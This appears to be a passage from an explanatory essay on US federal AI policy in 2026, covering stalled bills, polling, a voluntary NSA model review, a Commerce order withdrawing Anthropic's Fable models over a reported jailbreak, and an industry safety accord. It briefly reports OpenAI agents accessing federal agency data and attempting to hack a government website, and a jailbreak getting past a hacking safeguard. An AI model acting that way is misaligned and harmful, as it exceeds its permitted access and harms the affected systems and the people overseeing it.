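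Casar acknowledged that some people objected to stopping American companies before other countries had agreed to stop theirs. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which wants an enforceable deal with China, praised the sponsors but preferred "a more measured approach". The bill had no number when it was unveiled. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, gave it "long odds" in a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. Neither chamber has passed it.

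### The limits that became law

Congress can legislate on AI when the harm is specific and has visible victims. The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed on May 19, 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Websites must remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The House passed it 409 to 2. As of August 2026, it was the only enacted law in the *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list kept by the law firm Steptoe.

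Annual defense laws contain other narrow limits, which apply to the government itself. The law for 2025 made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of human control over the use of nuclear weapons. The law for 2026 required the Pentagon to bar AI made by the Chinese company DeepSeek from its systems. None of these laws restricts how powerful a model a private company may build.

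### What the public told pollsters

Most Americans appear to want more than this. In a July 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, a group that favors regulation, 72% of voters preferred to slow down AI development and 8% preferred to speed it up. In an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 58% of adults worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% worried more that it would go too far.

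In April and May 2025, Gallup asked adults a question that was closer to the choice Congress faced. They could choose to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, or to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty percent chose to keep the rules, and 9% chose faster development.

The results are consistent, but "rules for AI safety and data security" could mean anything from a privacy notice to a license. None of these questions mentioned a halt, lost jobs or savings, or China's response. The Future of Life Institute did ask about superintelligence and found that a majority favored waiting, but its poll also left out what people might lose by waiting.

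People can also hold an opinion without voting on it. Smith (2026) observes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that AI was rarely the headline issue in the November 2026 midterm campaign, though the vote may be a turning point for the industry.

### Why no general limit passed

Bullis (2026) counts dozens of bills to regulate or promote the AI industry in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. Their sponsors had different concerns, from bioweapons to layoffs, so a senator who supported one bill had little reason to give up time for another. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, told reporters that Congress never acts "until we have a holy heck moment".

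Preemption made agreement harder still. Industry and the White House wanted a federal law mainly to displace state ones. Democrats risked losing California's stronger rules if they accepted weak federal ones, while Republicans would have had to oppose their president to support strong rules. Trump could veto a bill, and overriding him would have taken two-thirds of both houses.

Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, and Lieu, who joins their House leadership, has told industry that the alternative to federal rules is fifty sets of state rules. A testing or shutdown law is now more likely than it was in 2025, but a simple majority could not override a veto.

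A treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, or 67 senators if all of them vote. No party has held that many seats since the 1960s, so at least some Republicans would have to agree. Hawley, Moran and Kennedy have each supported some kind of government check on AI, but three senators are far from enough, and supporting a test or an off switch at home does not commit them to accepting foreign inspectors.

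The president's support would change the vote count in Congress more than an election could. The Senate approved the 1987 missile treaty with the Soviet Union 93 to 5 after Ronald Reagan, a Republican, negotiated it. If Trump negotiated a tripwire agreement with China, many Republicans would probably support it, and Congress could adapt the Hawley-Blumenthal testing program to carry it out. A treaty banning superintelligence would start with much less support, since Sanders and Casar have announced no Republican co-sponsor even for a domestic ban.

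## How the stance held in 2026: a model withdrawn by order, a slowdown refused

Congress had passed no general limit on frontier models by the spring of 2026, so the administration had to use its existing powers to deal with a much more capable generation of them. The hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model, announced in April, had led officials to discuss reviewing new models before release. Between June and December, the administration set up a voluntary review of this kind, drove two models off the market, rejected a slowdown that the heads of leading AI companies wanted, and collected new pledges.

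### A review that companies could decline

The White House pulled the first version of its response on May 21. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's commentary *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), the draft would have asked developers to share their strongest models with the government for up to 90 days before release. Trump reportedly worried that this would hold American companies back against Chinese competitors. Executive Order 14409, which he signed on June 2, reduced the requested period to up to 30 days.

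Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026) quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, calling the shorter window "a game changer" that would let companies take part without delaying their releases. That month Sacks put the American lead over China at six to nine months. A 90-day delay to every new model would have used up a third to a half of that lead. The actual loss would have been smaller, because a company can keep preparing a model for release while the government examines it. Sacks also expected the government to review only models with "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities".

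The text of the order, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up the review as follows:

1. Several agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's codebreaking and electronic surveillance agency, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
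2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure.

The developer can decline to take part in any of this. The order adds that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban* (Martin, 2026) describes the order as requiring federal vetting, but the order's text does not require it.

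In one respect the order came closer to a tripwire than Biden's 2023 reporting rule, because the NSA would measure a dangerous ability directly rather than rely on the size of a training run. But a model that crosses the NSA's threshold only becomes eligible for a review. The order doesn't specify what should happen if the review goes badly or, as Arnold & Porter notes, if a developer declines to take part.

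Keeping the tests classified is understandable, because a published hacking test would give attackers ideas and developers could train their models to score just below the danger threshold. The agencies may share results with developers, but legislators and foreign governments would not know what level of danger Washington considered serious. A treaty would need a threshold that both sides could see.

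The order is much narrower than the 2023 definition of a dangerous model, which included help with weapons and evasion of human control. It would not cover a model that could guide a beginner through making a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking. The Congressional Research Service describes a shift from AI safety, such as making models follow human values, to AI security, such as protection from cyberattacks. It also points to three possible gaps in the review: major developers could decline to join, the criteria could be too narrow, and the review period could be too short to find the risks. Federal systems holding sensitive details of so many models would also attract spies and thieves.

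Three days after the order, Trump signed a national security memorandum with a different emphasis. It directs agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals", and to ensure the systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". So officials wanted controllable AI for their own use, but they also wanted the newest models quickly, which gave them a reason not to delay them.

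By early August the government had completed the voluntary framework, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI taking part. The first serious test of the administration's attitude came while the agencies were still designing the framework.

### Three days on the market

On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It restricted the related Mythos 5 mostly to vetted organizations. On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Lutnick ordered the company to suspend exports of both models and to prevent foreign nationals in the United States or abroad from using them, according to Global Government Forum, citing Reuters, which had seen the letter. The administration feared that intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could obtain the models, and that someone could use them for cyberattacks. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic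 Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

The immediate cause was a reported failure of one of Fable's safeguards meant to stop people from using the model to find software flaws for attacks. Anthropic said it understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak.

Anthropic disputed that the jailbreak justified the order. It said its own tests had found only a few known, minor bugs, which other public models could also find. If so, withdrawing Fable protected hardly anyone, because an attacker could use another product. However, a method that finds minor flaws in a short test might find serious ones for a more patient attacker, and the government may have had evidence it did not share. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a strong reason to play the problem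 down. Outsiders could not tell who was right because neither the letter nor the evidence had been disclosed.

Anthropic's second objection was about procedure. It did not deny that the government should be able to block an unsafe release, but wanted it to do so under a law that was "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts". It also warned that applying the same standard to every company "would essentially halt all new model deployments".

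That warning is plausible, because users have regularly found jailbreaks for the models on the market. If the government withdrew a model whenever someone got past a safeguard, very few would probably remain on sale. A workable rule would have to specify how much harm a jailbreak must make possible, and how much of that harm must go beyond what other models already allow. Anthropic essentially complained that Lutnick had specified neither.

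### A bar on foreigners that shut out Americans

Anthropic disabled both models for everyone and said this was the only way to comply with Lutnick's letter. As Reuters described it, the letter did not require Anthropic to withdraw the models from American customers.

The reason is that Anthropic would have had to check the passports of its whole customer base before it could lawfully serve anyone. By its own account, it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. An email address or credit card does not reveal citizenship, and blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the bar also covered foreigners living in the United States.

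Martin says the bar extended to Anthropic's own foreign employees. He quotes The New York Times, which called the order "unusually expansive" and noted that it could shut out staff in allied countries such as Canada and Britain. An engineer from Toronto who worked on the safeguard could not have run the model to repair it.

Lutnick's June order reflected a decision that foreigners should not have Fable, not that the model was too dangerous for anyone to use. The general shutdown followed from the way the company served its customers. The order fits well with Vance's 2025 comparison of AI to a sword that is dangerous in the wrong hands. A tripwire halt rests on a different judgment, that the model is too dangerous no matter who has it.

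Officials may have known the bar would close the models to everyone and chosen it for that reason, though nothing they published supports this reading. They already had the power to control exports, and a direct ban on a domestic product would have been much harder to justify in law.

### An uncertain legal basis

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concludes that the most likely basis for the order is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main law behind Commerce's controls on technology with both civilian and military uses. The act lets Commerce tell a company, in an unpublished letter, that it needs a license for any activity that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has often sent such "is-informed" letters to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment about particular customers in China, and wider,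 public restrictions often follow.

Just Security calls the breadth of this order unprecedented. Earlier letters used the same method but dealt with specific counterparties, while this one covered every foreign national in the world and applied to models that had been under no export restriction.

If Commerce did rely on this power, a court might have doubted that it applied, for two reasons. First, the reported danger was hacking, and finding flaws in software is not normally considered developing a weapon of mass destruction. Commerce might have had evidence that the models could also help with such weapons, or it might have relied on another provision. Second, there may not have been an export, because a foreigner who types questions into Fable never receives the model's weights, which stay on the company's servers. For models, the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule had controlled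 only the weights.

Anthropic complied and negotiated. That was probably wise, since export violations can bring heavy fines and prison sentences, and the 2018 act exempts most decisions made under it from the usual statute on judicial review.

Just Security contrasts two actions by the Commerce Department. In May 2025 the department announced that it would rescind the Biden rule, which had come with published terms and months of notice, because the rule would have "stifled American innovation". In June 2026 the department cut off access to two models overnight through a private letter.

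Just Security also finds it unclear why Commerce singled out Anthropic. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk earlier in the year, during the dispute over military use of Claude, so some observers suspected that the administration was targeting it. But Anthropic had also just released one of the most capable hacking models available, and a neutral official might also have started with Anthropic for that reason. Just Security urges Commerce to end the speculation by explaining the threat, the steps that would remove it, and whether other companies should expect the same treatment.

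### Who was bound, and by what

The June 12 order was a binding limit, unlike the 2023 pledges and the voluntary review Trump had approved ten days earlier. It applied to two models from one company, so OpenAI and Google would have had no duty under it even if their models had the same weakness.

A jailbreak that the government learned of after the model's release prompted the order. Commerce had published no threshold, so Anthropic could not have known in advance what finding would lead to an order. The NSA's classified tests might eventually provide such a threshold for hacking, but the agencies had until August 1 to develop them.

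The order restricted access to the model but not development. Anthropic could keep training the next model, and its American staff could keep working on the withdrawn one. Cutting off access is a sensible remedy for a danger that comes from outside users, such as hacking, but it would do much less about a model that its own developer could not control.

The Commerce secretary made the decision and could reverse it by withdrawing the letter or granting a license. No independent tester had to agree, and no public standard specified what Anthropic had to fix. After the shutdown, Anthropic's staff met administration officials to negotiate.

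The June order did not keep Anthropic's strongest public models off the market for long. By November the company was selling a successor, Claude Fable 5.2, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked above Google's newest model in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). A tripwire halt is also meant to be temporary, lasting only until the developer has repaired the problem.

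The licensing exclusion in Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 did not constrain Lutnick. It only prevents officials from reading that section as authority for a mandatory license, and does not limit their powers under other laws. A developer that took it as a promise that the government would never block a model misread it, though the White House's language about not stifling innovation encouraged the mistake.

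### Company heads ask to slow down

When campaigners asked for a pause in 2023, most heads of leading AI companies did not join them. But on September 12, 2026, Amodei said the industry should slow development to give safety measures time to catch up. ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report, also reports that Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly agreed.

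A slowdown is a vaguer request than a tripwire halt or a ban, since it needs no trigger and prohibits nothing. It might mean smaller training runs, longer tests before release, or fewer new models each year. The support was still remarkable because Altman had told senators in 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous, and all three men ran companies that stood to earn a great deal from moving fast.

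They could have started by slowing down their own companies. They probably didn't for the reason Anthropic gave in February when it dropped its promise to pause, that a careful company that stops alone falls behind the others. Only a government could have held all of them to the same pace.

Trump refused the next day. Reporters asked him at his golf resort in Ireland whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. He said the United States was leading China and he wanted "to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins". He conceded that "we can put guardrails" but did not specify any. He blamed the warnings on unidentified "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen".

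Trump's position was firmer than Vance's in May 2025, when Vance was unsure whether the government could pause and worried about what China would do. Trump also cited China, but he dismissed the danger itself. If he believes the feared events will not happen, a promise by China to stop would not persuade him to stop too.

His openness to guardrails still mattered, and other Republicans went further. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that AI needed "some guardrails, some safety measures" so that it "doesn't run away". He wanted company leaders and officials to work this out in one big meeting. But he called losing the American lead a national security threat and said nobody needed to panic. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, expected officials to meet that week to discuss next steps and thought the president would want to hear from members of Congress.

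### The chance to ask China

Since 2023, officials had argued that an American halt would be pointless or dangerous if China carried on. President Xi Jinping was due to meet Trump in the United States in late September 2026, and AI was likely to be on the agenda. The meeting was the best opportunity so far to find out whether China would carry on if the United States halted.

The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that the summit had made progress, but that Trump rejected calls to cooperate with China on AI safety. Biden had at least reached a shared statement with Xi in 2024 on human control of nuclear weapons.

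Trump's refusal is strong evidence against the hopeful reading of Vance's interview, on which the administration would pause if China did too. If Chinese behavior had been the administration's only objection, it would have had good reason to find out what China would do, and little to lose by holding talks. The refusal suggests that the objection was wider. Trump may have distrusted any promise Beijing made, or he may have wanted the American lead more than a joint limit. His remark in Ireland supports the second explanation, because he described AI as a contest with a winner.

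Still, cooperation on AI safety could range from exchanging research to mutual inspections. Trump's refusal of the general idea does not show how he would have answered a specific offer from Xi to stop training models above a set size and admit American inspectors. Beijing had not publicly made such an offer.

### A "morally binding" accord

On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, the AI division of Musk's SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the 2023 pledges, did not sign it.

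The accord's title is misleading for anyone following the debate over a superintelligence ban. In *AISN #83*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain that "super intelligence" in the accord simply means AI and is Trump's preferred name for it. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an order, signed the same day, replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Trump also asked Congress to write the new name into law. If it did, anyone drafting a ban would have to find another word for AI that far exceeds human abilities, or explain to voters why the bill did not prohibit the chatbots they already use.

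Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the accord as a deliberately light-touch, one-page document that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing". The commitments to which the companies later attached dates show what the layers are:

- technical controls on the models;
- an internal team that monitors safety;
- an external auditor;
- an independent committee of the company's board.

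Each layer is supposed to catch what the one before it misses. For example, if an AI agent starts opening files outside its assigned task, a technical control should block it, and if the control fails, the internal team should notice. The auditor checks whether the team is doing its job, and the board committee checks whether the company has kept to the accord.

On paper, this accord is better designed than the voluntary commitments of 2023, which required outside testing but included no way to check whether companies complied. But the companies choose and presumably pay the auditors, and none of the reported terms requires a company to stop training a model, or withhold one, after a bad audit. The Seoul commitments of 2024, which some of the same companies had signed, did include such a promise, though a voluntary one, so this accord was weaker on that point.

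Trump called the accord "morally binding", compared it to a constitution, and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". But a moral obligation carries no legal penalty, so the accord is a voluntary commitment. As with the 2023 pledges, the Federal Trade Commission could at most act against a company that lied about what it had done.

Basu also reports that the accord refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", which leaves room for a stricter federal system. The 2023 pledges had a similar clause, and no such system followed. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that Vance praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them. Atlantic Council's *What could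 make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord will work only if it is backed by binding enforcement or federal oversight.

Basu sees the accord as Washington's response to the "most alarming run" of AI safety failures so far. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. That month, Nextgov reported that OpenAI's agents had accessed data at the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and had tried to hack an Education Department website.

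The comparison with June is awkward for the administration. It issued that order within three days of the model's release, over a jailbreak that, by Anthropic's account, exposed minor bugs. The incidents in which OpenAI's agents reached into federal agencies' own data led to a voluntary accord, and no comparable order against OpenAI has become public. Officials could answer that the June order was meant to keep a capability from foreign governments, which an export control can do, and that Commerce had no ready power to act when an American company lost track of its own agents. That answer would imply that the administration lacked a tool for dealing with loss of control.

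### Deadlines for the accord

Trump gave the follow-up to a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. According to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026), the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead it. It had 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, according to *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). That period ends on February 1, 2027, if counted from Trump's announcement on October 4. The task force's purpose, according to that article's headline, is to prevent "overregulation", so a recommendation for a binding halt would be surprising.

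The accord originally had no dates. The task force met the signers on December 3, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company then agreed to do:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
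| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

Dates make a pledge easier to check, since on January 1 anyone can ask a company who its auditor is. But Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could sign a contract by the December deadline, then release several models before the first audit is complete. The last commitment is only to "aim" for a meeting.

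The technical controls are meant to stop models from doing things nobody asked them to do. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, quotes a White House statement that companies will monitor the alignment of their models to ensure that they "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". In September 2025 the president's science adviser dismissed "so-called 'existential risks'" as an ideological fixation. Fifteen months later his office took part in a meeting about keeping models from going beyond their instructions, which is a much smaller problem than human extinction but a related one.

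The incidents of 2026 changed what the administration was willing to discuss. It now accepted in writing that developers needed to guard against misbehavior by the models themselves. But it still left the standards to the companies, so each would decide how much unexpected access was too much.

### A request to pause one line of research

The December 3 meeting also dealt with cryptography. While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI had each found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and they had told the government before telling the public. The White House statement repeated the government's assessment that the discoveries did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat".

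The government was apparently more worried in private. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026) relays a New York Times report that the NSA asked both companies to stop cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency.

If the report is right, the NSA's request came closer to stopping development than anything else the administration did in 2026. The June order restricted who could use finished models, while the NSA wanted to stop the companies from using their models to discover something before anyone outside had misused it. The request also had a clear subject, unlike a general slowdown.

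But it was only a request, and it covered a single field. The companies could have complied in full while training larger models for every other purpose, and those models might also be better at breaking codes. The agency acted after the discovery, and nobody had agreed beforehand that there would be a pause if a model found such a weakness.

On December 5 the companies published the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), which announced no pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They withheld their methods and did not name the affected algorithms. They also moved up their switch to newer encryption standards, which the weaknesses do not affect, to the first half of 2027.

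The statement shows that the companies felt free to answer a national security request with measures they chose themselves, which they could not do with Lutnick's letter. It does not prove that they refused the request. They may have privately agreed to part of it, and restricting access to the findings is close to what the agency reportedly wanted.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued against slowing the research in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026). She favored careful disclosure, but thought no one could assume that such discoveries would stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Her argument resembles the one about China, but it is stronger because defenders also use research into weak codes to learn which ones to replace. A pause would therefore have delayed the repair along with the danger. Halting the training of a model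 that its developer cannot control would have little or none of this drawback.

### Tripwires or improvisation

In 2026 the administration produced every part of a tripwire, but never all in one measure. Executive Order 14409 provides for a threshold and a tester but no consequence. Lutnick's letter imposed a severe consequence without a condition set in advance. The accord provides for auditors but leaves the standards to the companies they audit.

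There is therefore a strong case for calling this improvisation. Within three weeks, the White House withdrew an order because it might slow American companies, signed a weaker one that disclaimed any licensing requirement, and then imposed what amounted to a recall on one of those companies. In September it responded to more serious incidents with pledges. This record would give a developer very little help in predicting which finding would lead to an order.

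The administration was nevertheless willing to stop a model. Before June, it was reasonable to doubt that a government so committed to the race with China would disable a leading American product. It did so within three days of the product's release, at great harm to the company and on evidence that the company disputed. Officials set aside the belief that "every day counts" in the race once they thought a foreign intelligence service might benefit. If the administration adopted a tripwire limited to hacking or to weapons, with American officials in charge, it would be committing in writing to a step it has already taken once.

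Improvising gives a president discretion. Without a published threshold, a president can act on an unforeseen danger, spare a cooperating company, and never has to stop a model merely because it failed a test. Thresholds have also proved hard to set, as Anthropic found with its own policy. These are real benefits for a government that expects emergencies to be rare and easy to recognize.

The order to Anthropic gives companies a reason to avoid the voluntary review. A company that gives the NSA a model for 30 days may be giving the government evidence for an order against it, and no published standard defines which findings would justify one. Staying out is also risky, since Commerce may learn of a weakness after release, as it did with Fable. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how the Anthropic order affects the industry's compliance. If officials announced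 in advance which results would lead to an order and which repairs would lift it, companies would have much less reason to withhold their worst test results.
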